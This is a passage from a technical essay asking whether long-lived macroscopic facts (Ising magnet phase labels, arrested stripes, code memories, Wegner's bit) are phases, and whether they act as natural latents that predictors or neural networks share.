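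To correct a mismatch, a cell has to distinguish the original strand from the new one. In the bacterium *E. coli*, the new strand lacks certain chemical marks for a few minutes, and the repair system cuts the unmarked strand. *Real-time monitoring of replication errors' fate* reports that this system corrects over 99% of copying errors.

Damage between cell divisions is harder to undo. The model in *The clock-like accumulation of germline and somatic mutations* assumes that once such damage is repaired, nothing distinguishes the new letters from the old. Suppose damage occurs at rate $u$ per base pair, a repair inserts a wrong letter with probability $\epsilon$, and the cell corrects the resulting mismatch with probability $p$. If all this happens well before the next division, lasting mutations accumulate at a rate of about $u\epsilon(1-p)$.

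DNA repair uses energy to correct errors, as a physical machine running Toom's rule would. But while Toom's rule pushes every region towards one of two global states, DNA repair restores whatever sequence the original strand has, so it can preserve any sequence. If an error escapes correction, the cell copies it as faithfully as the rest, and it persists unless natural selection removes it. A longer genome is also more likely to contain an error.

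### Arrested states

If B covers only facts whose lifetimes grow without limit, it excludes barrier-protected records but still includes some arrested states, in which a system gets stuck on the way to equilibrium.

When a two-dimensional Ising grid in a random configuration is cooled instantly to zero temperature, a spin then always flips if this lowers the energy, half the time if the energy stays the same, and never if the energy would rise. Regions of up and down spins form and grow. In *Freezing in Ising Ferromagnets*, Spirin, Krapivsky and Redner found that about a third of their simulated grids froze into straight stripes instead of ending with all spins in one direction. Extrapolating from periodic grids with sides of up to 512, they estimated a frequency of 31.5%.

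A stripe freezes because each spin along a flat wall matches three of its four neighbours, so flipping it would raise the energy. A spin at the corner of an island matches only two and can flip without raising the energy, which is why islands disappear.

In *Freezing into Stripe States in Two-Dimensional Ferromagnets* (2009), Barros, Krapivsky and Redner later derived the frequency of stripes from percolation theory, which studies when random regions connect across a grid. They obtained 33.9% for periodic square grids and 35.6% for square grids with free edges. Soon after the cooling, some region crosses the grid. If it crosses in only one direction, it must become a stripe, because the later smoothing of the walls does not change how the regions connect. In their simulations, the layout after 200 rounds of updates matched the final one in more than 99.8% of cases.

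Above zero temperature, stripes eventually disappear, and Spirin and colleagues estimate how long this takes. Flipping one spin on a flat wall makes a dent, which costs 4 units of energy and takes a time of about $e^{4/T}$. The dent then grows or shrinks at random and has a chance of about $1/L$ of spreading along the whole wall. The wall therefore moves by one place in a time of about $L\,e^{4/T}$. To meet, the two walls have to wander a distance of about $L$, which takes about $L^2$ such moves. The total is

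$$L^3 e^{4/T}.$$

For a grid of side 100 at $T=0.4$, this is about $2\times10^{10}$ updates per spin. The majority direction of a magnetised grid of the same size and temperature would last about $10^{433}$ updates per spin.

The stripe's lifetime still grows without limit as $L$ increases, so the stripe's position is a lasting macroscopic fact even in the narrowed sense. But it is not a phase label, because the two-dimensional magnet's only phases are up and down. An infinite grid does not freeze into stripes. *Nature vs. Nurture in Complex (and Not-so-Complex) Systems* (Stein, 2018) presents a theorem that every spin on such a grid keeps flipping forever, even at zero temperature.

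A defender could narrow B again and require lifetimes that grow exponentially, but this version also runs into trouble in three dimensions. Spirin and colleagues found that only about one in a thousand three-dimensional grids with side 30 reached a uniform state. Typically, an up region and a down region interlocked, each crossing the grid in all three directions. Some spins on the border could keep flipping without raising the energy, while the overall shape stayed the same. At low temperatures, the estimated lifetime of such a shape is about $e^{4L^2/T}$. The full definition of a phase covers some flat borders in three dimensions, so the defender can claim part of this case, but only by counting a border's position as part of the label.

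Random interactions can produce permanent memory even on a line. Stein considers a chain of spins in which each bond between neighbours has a random strength and randomly favours agreement or disagreement. At zero temperature, if a bond is stronger than the bonds on either side of it, its two spins never change again once they satisfy it. They determine the final values of the spins around them, out to the nearest weak bonds. Half of these strong bonds are satisfied at the start, so a typical spin's final value depends on the initial state in half of all cases and on the random order of updates in the other half. Yet the chain has only one phase above zero temperature.

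Window glass is a familiar arrested state. If a liquid cools quickly enough, its molecules stop rearranging before they can form a crystal, and the solid keeps a disordered arrangement that depends on how it cooled. It is less clear whether such arrangements are phases. Spin glasses are magnets with disordered interactions. *Expansion creates spin-glass order in finite-connectivity models* (Placke, Sommers and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuing dispute about spin glasses in three dimensions. One theory predicts very many distinct equilibrium states, and another predicts only two, which are related by flipping every spin.

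### Memories with very many states

Error-correcting codes are easier to analyse. One example has 1,000 spins and 500 checks, where each check involves six spins chosen at random and each spin belongs to three checks. A check is satisfied, which lowers the energy, if the product of its six spins is $+1$. Configurations that satisfy every check are called codewords. There are typically $2^{500}$ of them, so the code can store 500 bits.

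Hong, Guo and Lucas (2024), in *Quantum memory at nonzero temperature in a thermodynamically trivial system*, explain why large codes of this kind last. As spins flip away from a codeword, the number of violated checks grows at least in proportion to the number of flipped spins, until a fixed fraction of all the spins have flipped. The energy barrier therefore grows with the number of spins $n$. At low temperatures, the memory's lifetime is exponential in $n$, while for the two-dimensional magnet it is exponential only in the side length.

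The free energy nevertheless shows no phase transition. None of the checks is redundant, so every pattern of satisfied and violated checks occurs in exactly $2^{500}$ configurations. At equilibrium, the checks therefore behave like 500 independent coins whose bias changes smoothly with temperature. In the two-dimensional magnet, by contrast, the pairs around a square constrain one another.

Most low-energy valleys in such a landscape contain no codeword. Sommers and Huse (2026), in *Stable valleys in the glassy landscape of a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code*, study a network in which seven spins meet at each vertex and must satisfy a small code there. They calculate how the number of typical valleys grows with temperature. If each violated vertex adds one unit of energy, their low-temperature formula implies that a network of 10,000 vertices at $T=0.1$ has about $10^{14}$ such valleys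 for each codeword.

They also find evidence that some valleys are stable when the energy is fixed but not when the system exchanges heat with its surroundings. In these cases, energy conservation helps keep the system in its valley, even though which valley it is in is not itself a conserved quantity.

Whether a valley is a phase depends on the definition. Placke and colleagues use one that applies directly to large finite systems. They count a set of configurations as a component of the Gibbs distribution if the configurations surrounding it are much less probable than the set itself, and increasingly so as the system grows. Any local dynamics that keeps the Gibbs distribution stationary then takes a very long time to leave the set. By this definition, the up and down states of a cold magnet are components, and so are the valleys of suitable codes. However, the number of possible "labels"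 for a valley grows exponentially with the size of the system.

It is also much harder to read. A small patch of a cold magnet usually reveals the magnet's one-bit label, whereas in the code with 1,000 spins, a region of 20 spins can reveal at most 20 of the 500 stored bits.

### A bit that no small region shows

In 1971 Franz Wegner introduced a model that stores a single bit, and no small region of the model contains any information about that bit. *Self-correction in Wegner's 3D Ising lattice gauge theory* (Poulin, Melko and Hastings, 2018) studied it as a memory. The spins sit on the edges of a three-dimensional cubic lattice that is periodic in every direction. A square face contributes $-1$ to the energy if the product of its four spins is $+1$, and $+1$ otherwise. The stored bit is the product of the spins along a vertical line that runs all the way round the lattice.

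Suppose we flip every vertical edge that crosses some horizontal plane. Each face contains either none or two of these edges, so the energy does not change. But every vertical line crosses the plane once, so the bit changes sign. The plane can be at any height, so for any small region we can choose one that misses it. The region therefore has exactly the same statistics for both values of the bit.

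Reading the bit takes some work, because one thermally flipped spin on the line reverses the product. Poulin and colleagues describe a procedure that uses every spin:

1. Find all the faces whose product is $-1$. They mark the borders of patches of flipped spins.
2. Find the smallest patches that have these borders.
3. Flip the spins in those patches back, then multiply the spins along a vertical line.

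A patch can corrupt the bit only by growing until it spans the lattice, and its border must first become about as long as the lattice is wide. A version of Peierls's argument shows that such long borders are exponentially rare below a temperature of about 1.24. In simulations, the memory fails at about 1.31.

This memory survives a weak magnetic field, although an equilibrium Ising magnet's does not. Without a field, flipping the six spins around any corner of the lattice leaves the energy unchanged. At any temperature above zero, these flips keep about half of all the spins down, so a field has no large block of aligned spins to act on. This thermal disorder outweighs a field that is weak compared with the temperature, so the memory's protection from the field depends on heat. Stahl, Placke and colleagues (2026), in *Slow mixing and emergent one-form symmetries in three-dimensional Z2 gauge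 theory*, proved that the bit's lifetime in such a field still grows exponentially with the lattice's side. Thorngren extended the result to every weak enough local disturbance.

Poulin and colleagues also give a general reason why the label of an equilibrium memory this strong cannot be readable from a local average, such as the magnetisation. If it were, a weak field that favours one value of that average would eventually erase the other. Toom's rule avoids this constraint because it does not approach equilibrium under an energy function, and its label is both robust and readable from a small patch.

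Wegner's bit is not a phase label under the exact, infinite-system definition. The statistics of finite regions determine a Gibbs measure on an infinite lattice, and these statistics are the same for both values of the bit, so the two states approach the same measure as the lattice grows. Under a definition based on bottlenecks, the two states are distinct.

The usual test with a small field also misses such memories. Chesi, Loss and colleagues (2009), in *Thermodynamic stability criteria for a quantum memory*, applied the test to stabiliser codes, a large class of quantum error-correcting codes, and showed that the average of every stored observable vanishes in any number of dimensions, even those where such codes can make good memories.

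### The medium and the message

A defender of B can reply that records depend on phases even if they are not phase labels. Hong and colleagues point out that hard disks rely on the two stable magnetic states of a ferromagnet. Above a certain temperature, a grain loses its magnetisation and can't store anything. Paper and the insulator in flash memory must be solid. Surroundings also help old DNA last. *Bone Type Selection for Human Molecular Genetic Identification of Skeletal Remains* attributes its survival in bone to binding with the mineral, which slows one of the reactions that break it down. According to *Patterns of aDNA damage through time and environments*, DNA in dried plant specimens decays nearly eight times as fast as in the bones of moas, an extinct group of birds.

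This explains the medium but not what is written on it. Two pages with different texts can be in the same solid phase, so we can't tell from the phase which text is on which page. Rewriting a disk changes its data without changing the phase of its material. The phase helps determine how high the barriers are, but the writer determines which side of each barrier the system starts on.

The medium doesn't always need to be in a special phase, either. A DNA molecule keeps its sequence in the liquid inside a cell because chemical bonds hold its chain together. One of the most durable packages *DNA storage* describes is silica, in which DNA would survive an estimated 2 million years at −18°C. This silica is a glass, so the medium is itself in an arrested state.

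The defender could go further and treat each magnetic grain as a small magnet with its own phase label, making the data a long list of labels. This is reasonable for a single grain, since its atoms are magnetized in the same direction, and that direction is what remains of a phase label in a small system. But the list is not a phase label of the whole disk, and it doesn't last longer on a larger disk. If every local switch with two stable positions counted as a phase, the theorems about infinite systems would no longer support B.

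| Fact | Why it lasts | Readable from any part? | Phase label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority direction of a large cold magnet with no field | The cost of a wall grows with the magnet | Yes | Yes |
| Majority value under Toom's rule | The rule shrinks islands of every size | Yes | Yes, for histories |
| Energy of an isolated gas | Collisions conserve it | Yes, from the temperature and density | No |
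| Direction of one magnetic grain | Barrier of fixed height | Yes, within the grain | Only loosely |
| Data on a disk or text on a page | A separate barrier for each grain or bit of pigment | No | No |
| DNA sequence in a living lineage | Chemical bonds, copying and repair | From almost any cell, but not from part of a molecule | No |
| Position of a stripe in a cooled two-dimensional grid | Flat walls move very slowly, or not at all at zero temperature | No | No |
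| Arrangement of molecules in a glass | Rearrangement is extremely slow | No | Disputed |
| Codeword or valley in a large random code | The barrier grows with the number of spins | No, each part shows only its own share | Only by the bottleneck definition |
| Stored bit in Wegner's model | Long borders are exponentially rare | No, reading it takes the whole lattice | Only by the bottleneck definition |

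## When a phase label is also a shared concept

Suppose Alice and Bob both use the left side of a large, cold Ising grid to predict the right side. Alice remembers only whether most spins point up or down. Bob remembers every spin in a column down the middle of the grid. They can predict distant spins almost equally well, although their models contain different variables. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out the general problem that two theories can agree on everything we can test and still differ completely in their internal structure.

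Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study latent variables, which a predictor does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. They consider two predictors, Alice and Bob, and ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever model he uses. Their answer gives an exact sense in which a phase label can be a concept that different predictors share.

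### Mediation and redundancy

Divide the observations into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two patches of the grid. A latent $\Lambda$ mediates between them if they are independent once we know its value:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

A latent $R$ is redundant if each part alone determines it, so that $R=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

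Either condition is easy to meet without the other. Bob's column mediates exactly between the two sides of the grid, because only neighbouring spins interact, but it contains many details that can't be recovered from either side. A constant is redundant but accounts for none of the correlation between the two sides. A natural latent meets both conditions, so it contains all the information that the two parts share, and only that information.

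The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Given the value of the mediator $\Lambda$, the two parts are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But both are equal to $R$, and two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so $R$ has a single value for each value of $\Lambda$.

If Alice's variable is natural, it is therefore a function of any mediator Bob might use, provided that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations. Conversely, if Alice's mediator is a function of any mediator Bob might use, it is natural. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, because each trivially mediates between the two. Alice's mediator must then be a function of each one alone, which makes it redundant, and therefore natural. Two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, because each is also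 a mediator.

For Bob's column, the theorem implies that the majority direction must be recoverable from the remembered spins, and it is, because most of them point that way. But Bob doesn't need a separate variable for that direction. He could work it out by counting the spins, though his model might never do so. This limits the theorem's support for Claim C, that the robust high-level beliefs of a good predictor are about phase-like variables. If all the information a network uses to predict one patch from another passes through a set of activations, and the network predicts perfectly, those activations are a mediator and must determine the label. The theorem doesn't require any single activation, or any simple combination of them, to represent the label.

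In practice, both conditions hold only approximately. The mediation error $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share once we know $\Lambda$. The redundancy error $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the uncertainty about $R$ that remains after we see only one part. We measure both in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The uncertainty about $R$ that remains once we know $\Lambda$ is then at most

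$$\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses it in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates exactly between the batches. The redundant variable is whether most of the first batch came up heads, and seeing only the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. By the theorem, knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair.

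### Reading the label from a patch

The phase label of an infinite magnet has one bit of uncertainty before we observe any spins. At $T=2J$, a single spin points against the phase 4.4% of the time, so observing one spin reduces the uncertainty to 0.262 bits.

Seeing one of its neighbours as well helps less than seeing a distant spin, because wrong spins tend to occur together. By Onsager's exact formula for the energy, neighbours disagree 6.4% of the time at this temperature, and then they give no evidence about the label. When they agree, both are wrong 1.3% of the time. On average, 0.160 bits of uncertainty about the label remain. Two spins very far apart disagree more often, 8.5% of the time, but when they agree, both are wrong only 0.2% of the time. The average remaining uncertainty is then 0.105 bits.

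For a larger patch, we can estimate the error from the surface tension $\tau$, which is the free energy per unit length of a wall between up and down regions, divided by temperature. Suppose we guess the label by a majority vote in a patch of side $\ell$. In an up magnet, the vote is wrong only if down spins fill at least half the patch. A single square island of that area has a border of length $2.8\,\ell$, so the probability is about $e^{-2.8\tau\ell}$, apart from a prefactor. At $T=2J$, where $\tau=0.228$, this estimate gives about 2.5 in a million for a patch of side 20.

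| What we see at T = 2J | Uncertainty left about the label |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit |
| One spin | 0.262 bits |
| Two neighbouring spins | 0.160 bits |
| Two spins very far apart | 0.105 bits |
| A patch of 20 by 20 spins | Roughly 0.00005 bits |

Surface tension also explains why distant patches are nearly independent once we know the label. In the up phase, two spins at a distance $r$ are correlated mainly through islands that cover both. The border of such an island must run from one spin to the other and back, so its length is at least about $2r$, and the correlation falls roughly as $e^{-2\tau r}$. At $T=2J$, this factor is about one in 10,000 for a distance of 20 sites and about $10^{-20}$ for a distance of 100.

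The mediation error is thus negligible for two patches of side 20 that are 100 sites apart, and the theorem's bound is about 0.0001 bits. Any variable that accounts for everything these patches have in common therefore determines the label almost completely.

Every phase label mediates between small patches that are far enough apart, because within any extremal Gibbs measure, what happens in a small region becomes independent of what happens far away. Redundancy is an extra condition that some labels fail. In the three-dimensional magnet whose outside spins hold a flat border in place, the full label includes the border's position, but a patch far above the border contains mostly up spins regardless of the border's exact position. A phase label is therefore a natural latent only if we can determine it from each of the patches we compare.

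### Predicting locally once the label is known

A world model cannot keep track of how every patch of a large system bears on every other. The magnet's label makes this unnecessary. Observations in one patch change the predictor's belief $q$ that the magnet is in the up phase. To predict a distant patch, the predictor uses a local model of the up phase with weight $q$ and a local model of the down phase with weight $1-q$. The probability that a distant spin is up is then

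$$\frac{1+(2q-1)\,m}{2},$$

where $m$ is the spontaneous magnetisation. At $T=2J$, a belief of 0.97 gives a probability of 0.93. The predictor can ignore every other detail of the first patch.

This works only if each spin still depends directly on nearby spins alone once the label is fixed. That holds for an infinite magnet, since $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ have the same local conditional probabilities as any mixture of them. In a finite magnet, however, the condition "most spins are up" involves the whole grid. If the numbers of up and down spins are nearly equal, whether one spin can flip depends on all the others.

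A weak magnetic field can replace the condition. For a million spins at $T=2J$, the sum $S$ of the spins is about 911,000 in the up state, with typical fluctuations of about 900, and about $-911{,}000$ in the down state. Suppose the field multiplies the probability of each configuration by $e^{S/30{,}000}$, up to normalization. The up state is then about $10^{26}$ times as likely as the down state, so it has almost all the probability. Within the up state, typical fluctuations change the factor by only about 3%, so the relative probabilities stay nearly the same. The factor is a product of single-spin terms, so the new distribution involves only single spins and neighbouring pairs.

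This argument is only a sketch. It treats the distribution of $S$ as two narrow peaks, neglects the configurations between them, and doesn't define how close the two distributions should be. It also needs a number, here 30,000, that is much larger than the width of each peak and much smaller than the distance between the peaks. Near the critical temperature, there may be no such number for a grid of moderate size.

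*Abstractions as Redundant Information* extends Wentworth's Telephone Theorem to general systems with local interactions. Wentworth starts with a sample of all the variables, discards one at random, redraws it from its distribution given the others, and repeats this indefinitely. The information about the original sample that survives is his candidate for an abstraction. One of his examples is a spinning gear. If we discard the velocities of the atoms in one small piece of metal, we can still infer how fast the gear is turning from the other pieces, so the new velocities will match that speed.

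For the Ising model, this procedure is exactly Glauber dynamics, so Wentworth's test for an abstraction is the same memory test we used for Claim A, that phase labels are long-lived. On an infinite grid at equilibrium, a new draw can give a spin either value, so a quantity that no draw ever changes cannot depend on any finite set of spins. Such a quantity is a tail observable, and the phase label determines all tail observables. For this model, the procedure therefore preserves exactly the information in the phase label.

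Wentworth states two general theorems about what holds once we know the surviving information. The first is that the variables still interact only locally, and the second is that variables far apart in the network of interactions are independent. He gives only proof sketches and expects them to contain subtle errors in how they handle infinite limits.

The limits matter because in a finite system where every combination of values is possible, the procedure eventually erases everything. In one of Wentworth's examples, we measure a stick $n$ times, each time with a typical error of $\sigma$, then alternately redraw the length given the measurements and the measurements given the length. Each round shifts the estimate by about $\sigma/\sqrt n$ in a random direction, so after $t$ rounds it has moved by about $\sigma\sqrt{t/n}$. The original estimate survives only while $t$ is much smaller than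 $n$. The label of a cold magnet of side $L$ survives for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with $L$, so it is a much better example of lasting information than the stick's length.

A reader's comment on *Abstractions as Redundant Information* adds that the second theorem assumes that a summary contains all the surviving information, but doesn't show that this summary is small. The summary is a single bit for the two-dimensional magnet, but no general result guarantees that it would be similarly small for a realistic environment.

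### Sharing across space and across time

A natural latent can also connect two moments in time. Wentworth and Lorell consider a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. If one component of the state almost certainly stays the same over some period, and by the end the rest no longer depends on where it started, then that component is an approximate natural latent between the first and last states. This is because the component can be read from either state and nothing else connects the two.

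The majority direction of a magnet with side 100 at $T=2J$ is an example. It lasts roughly $6\times10^{19}$ updates per spin, while the details of the configuration change much faster. If we take two snapshots a million updates per spin apart, the chance that the majority has reversed is about 2 in 100 trillion. Apart from the majority direction, the two snapshots share almost no information.

This links lasting facts directly to natural latents, but it applies to every kind of lasting fact, including some that are not phase labels. The atoms in a hard disk vibrate differently from one moment to the next while the data stay the same, so the data are a natural latent between two snapshots of the disk. They are not a natural latent between two regions of the disk, because you can't learn what is stored in one region by reading the other. The same is true of messages stored in the error-correcting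 codes discussed earlier.

The opposite case is a gas that exchanges heat with a room. Its temperature at any moment is nearly the same throughout, but an hour later it may have changed.

| Fact | Natural latent between distant regions? | Natural latent between distant times? | Phase label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority direction of a large cold magnet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Temperature of an insulated gas | Yes | Yes | No |
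| Temperature of a gas in a room that warms and cools | Yes | No | No |
| Data on a hard disk | No | Yes | No |
| Codeword in a large random code | No | Yes | Only by the bottleneck definition |

The time version of the theorem does not support claim B, that long-lived macroscopic facts are phase labels. The space version is more selective because it excludes disks and codes, but it still includes temperature.

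### Settings that look like labels

Temperature and the bias of a die are settings, not phase labels, yet Wentworth and Lorell use both as examples of natural latents. Any moderately large piece of a gas gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and distant pieces are nearly independent once we know the temperature. Each of two batches of 500 rolls gives a good estimate of the die's bias, and the batches are exactly independent given the true bias.

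A predictor that is uncertain about a setting averages over the setting's possible values, just as it averages over phases when it is uncertain about a phase label. Suppose we see a single magnet with mostly up spins and don't know whether an outside field is present. The spins could point up because of the field, or because the magnet happened to settle that way without one. To tell which, we might need to see other magnets under the same conditions. Evidence that a network represents a natural latent is therefore not by itself evidence that it represents a phase label.

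Labels with a few distinct values do differ from continuous settings in how completely two observers can share them. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) supposes that Alice and Bob each see a separate long run of rolls of the same die. The redundancy error here is the amount that Bob's run would add to what Alice already knows about the bias. His run doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate, which is worth

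$$\tfrac12\log_2 2=\tfrac12\text{ bit}.$$

This half bit remains however long the runs are. More data makes both estimates more precise, but they can always differ at a finer digit.

For the magnet's label, the corresponding error falls exponentially with the side length of the patch, because there is no phase between up and down. Rounding a continuous quantity to a few values removes much of the difficulty, but borderline cases remain. In Wentworth and Lorell's coin example, 1,000 tosses still leave 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority, and this falls only as one over the square root of the number of tosses. A patch of 400 spins leaves about a thousandth as much uncertainty about the magnet's label.

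*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* also derives an identity that holds for any latent and any two observations:

$$I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)+I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)=I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2)-I(X_1;X_2)+I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that two things carry about each other, and a bar means "given". The left side adds up what each observer would still learn about the latent from the other's observation. The right side is the information that both observations together give about the latent, minus the information they share with each other, plus any information they share once the latent is known.

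We can check this for two very distant spins at $T=2J$. Together they give 0.895 bits of information about the label. They share 0.581 bits with each other, and the label explains all of this. The terms on the right sum to 0.314 bits, so each spin adds 0.157 bits about the label to what the other gives. As we replace the spins with larger and larger patches, the first two terms both approach one bit, and their difference approaches zero.

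Exact natural latents are very rare. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) connects them to two quantities from information theory, which must be equal for an exact natural latent to exist. Péter Gács and János Körner defined the first in 1973 as the amount of information in the largest variable that both observers can compute with certainty. Aaron Wyner defined the second in 1975 as the least information a variable needs to explain all the dependence between the observations.

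A little noise can make the Gács–Körner quantity much smaller than the mutual information. Suppose that Alice holds a fair random bit and Bob holds a copy, but 1% of the time his copy is replaced by a fresh random bit. They still share 0.955 bits of mutual information. But every combination of values is now possible, so they cannot compute any informative variable on which they are certain to agree, and the Gács–Körner quantity falls from one bit to zero. It is also zero for any two separate finite patches of a magnet above zero temperature, because any pattern in one patch can occur with any pattern in the other. Exact natural latents over patches therefore need infinite patches, just as exact phase labels need an infinite grid.

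### Facts that no small part reveals

Many ordinary concepts seem to fail the redundancy condition. An atom's position and velocity give almost no information about whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. That information lies in how a very large number of atoms are arranged, and information theorists call such jointly held information synergistic. Wegner's stored bit is an extreme case, since no small region of the lattice contains any information about it.

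One reply is to use larger parts. A dog's face, a sample of its fur, or a fragment of its DNA is enough to identify it as a dog, because animals contain many separate clues to their species. Using larger parts doesn't obviously work for an intricate machine in which the position of each arm is compatible with several quite different tasks.

Another reply is to treat successive moments as the parts, since each frame of a film shows that the animal is a dog. But then every lasting fact would count as a shared concept, including the contents of a hard disk.

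A third proposal, requiring only that most small random samples of the parts reveal the fact, is too weak. Secret sharing, a method from cryptography, provides a counterexample. Adi Shamir's scheme can divide a secret into 1,000 shares so that any 20 of them reveal it, while any 19 reveal nothing about it. Two separate groups of 20 shares both determine the secret, so it is redundant between them. But it isn't a mediator, because any 20 shares also determine all the others, so each group still reveals everything about the other after we learn the secret. The natural latent between the groups is the full rule that generated the shares, which contains far more information than the secret.

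Information is also hard to divide cleanly into redundant and synergistic portions. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) examines ways to divide the information two variables provide about a third, using measures of redundancy based on the ideas of Gács and Körner and of Wyner. It shows that these measures cannot guarantee nonnegative portions.

This objection doesn't apply to ordinary phase labels such as the magnet's, because a modest patch reveals them. It is a stronger objection to the idea that natural latents cover all high-level concepts. If they don't, a predictor may have many useful beliefs that are about neither natural latents nor phase labels.

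### How to divide the observations

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree on how to split the observations into parts, and the choice can determine whether a natural latent exists. If we split the cold magnet's grid like a chessboard, with the black squares as one part and the white squares as the other, each part reveals the label. But every spin's neighbours are in the other part, so the parts remain strongly dependent even when we know the label, and the label is therefore not a mediator.

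The left and right halves of the grid are also unsuitable, because spins on either side of the dividing line influence each other directly. The information the halves share along this line grows with the line's length, so in a large grid it far exceeds the single bit in the label. The label accounts for nearly everything the parts share only if we leave a wide enough gap between them.

A defender can reply that the exact choice of patches rarely matters, because any two patches that are large enough and far enough apart give the same label. But the choice does matter when a system has several components. Suppose two cylinders of gas press against opposite sides of a movable piston that does not conduct heat. Patches within one cylinder share both a temperature and a pressure, while patches in different cylinders share only the pressure. These facts about the gases don't depend on who describes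 them, but the natural latent we find still depends on which patches we compare.

The number of parts matters too. If we treat each of 1,000 die rolls as a separate part, we can't estimate the bias from any single part. *Natural Latents: The Math* allows a weaker form of redundancy, which only requires that we can work out the latent after dropping any one part. The bias meets this condition because we can estimate it from the other 999 rolls. However, the weaker condition gives looser bounds, and the error bound Wentworth and Lorell prove also grows with the number of parts. They recommend grouping the rolls into two halves instead, as we grouped spins into patches. This gives good bounds between the groups but doesn't describe the structure within each one.

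### Small disagreements and critical points

The translatability theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob give exactly the same probabilities to the observations. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which nearly equal probabilities are not enough.

Suppose a channel receives a message of a million random bits and outputs another million. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the message, while Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of $2^{-50}$. By the standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, compared with two million bits of observations. Yet for Alice the message is a natural latent with a million bits of information, while for Bob the empty latent, which contains no information, is natural to within a billionth of a bit.

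A partial repair is to build a particular latent from each person's probabilities by redrawing each variable given the others. If the two people's probabilities are close, the two latents provably cannot differ too much, though the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows.

Some readers replied that the original behaviour is reasonable, because fifty bits of evidence is enough to overturn a hypothesis that began with odds of a quadrillion to one in its favour, and someone who changes their mind that completely might well need new concepts. One reader expected such jumps at phase transitions in particular, and the magnet supports this view. Suppose one observer believes the temperature of an infinite grid is 2.26 and another believes it is 2.28. They make similar predictions about small patches. But only the lower temperature allows two phases, so the first observer needs a one-bit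 label to predict distant patches, while the second needs no label.

Close to the critical temperature, the label is also harder to use as a concept. At $T=2.26J$, observing a single spin leaves 0.71 bits of uncertainty about the label. A patch needs a side of about 640 to identify the label as reliably as a patch of side 20 does at $T=2J$. The patches also have to be much further apart, because the distance over which the correlation within a phase falls by a factor of $e$ grows from about 2 sites to about 70. An infinite grid still has a natural latent at this temperature, but not for an observer who can see only small patches.

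At the critical temperature, the grid has a single phase and no label, yet distant spins remain correlated. The correlation falls only as $r^{-1/4}$ with distance $r$, so increasing the distance 10,000-fold reduces it by a factor of 10. Larger patches must be separated by proportionally larger gaps to be equally independent. No single bit accounts for what the patches share, because they have many features in common to different degrees, such as the average spins of regions of different sizes.

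*Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* (2026) previews a theory of such partly shared features for the simplest case, in which all the variables are jointly normal. In this theory, the best shared summary keeps the strongly correlated features and drops the weakly correlated ones entirely. As two observers move apart and correlations fall, their shared concept should therefore lose its components one at a time instead of gradually blurring. A critical magnet is not Gaussian, and it is still unknown whether its patches follow the same pattern.

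## What neural networks learn from systems with known phases

According to Claim C, a good predictor's robust high-level beliefs are about phase-like variables. This is hard to test on most data because nobody knows in advance what those variables are. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish discovering an unknown concept in a network from checking for one we already have in mind, and checking is usually easy. Spin systems allow such a check because we know that a large cold magnet's phase label is the direction most of its spins point.

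### Telling cold from hot

Physicists have trained learning algorithms on Ising configurations for about ten years, usually to locate the critical temperature. *Attention to Order* (Özönder, 2025) reviews this history. One early method was principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which samples vary most. For a cold magnet, that direction is the magnetisation, so the variation along it grows sharply below a temperature of about 2.27. The method fails when order takes a more complex form, such as the vortices in a magnet whose spins can point anywhere in a plane.

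An algorithm that locates this boundary between regimes may still be unable to tell which phase a cold sample is in.

In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, to classify Ising snapshots of 16 by 16 spins as ordered or disordered. They deliberately included ordered snapshots with unusually low magnetisation among the 300 used for training. They compared the neurons' activations with each snapshot's energy, magnetisation and absolute magnetisation. The activation of every neuron in the final layer rose or fell almost exactly in step with the energy, whether the network had learned steadily or through grokking.

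Energy works better than magnetisation here because it distinguishes a frozen stripe from a hot magnet. On a periodic grid of side 16, a half-up, half-down stripe state with two straight walls has zero magnetisation, like a typical hot magnet. But only 32 of its 512 neighbouring pairs disagree, or 6%, compared with about 22% in a magnet at $T=2.5$.

The energy is also a shortcut that the network can compute from neighboring spins. A filter two pixels wide can detect neighbors that point in opposite directions, and the rest of the network only has to count those pairs. Flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged, so a layer that tracks only energy contains no information about whether the magnet points up or down. These networks classified the regime correctly without keeping that phase label.

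This shows that a network won't necessarily represent a phase label just because its training data have one. It doesn't refute Claim C, because the task didn't require the label. Manning-Coe and colleagues also chose their data and architecture to favour the energy. Earlier studies they cite found that networks used a mixture of energy and magnetisation.

### Predicting hidden spins

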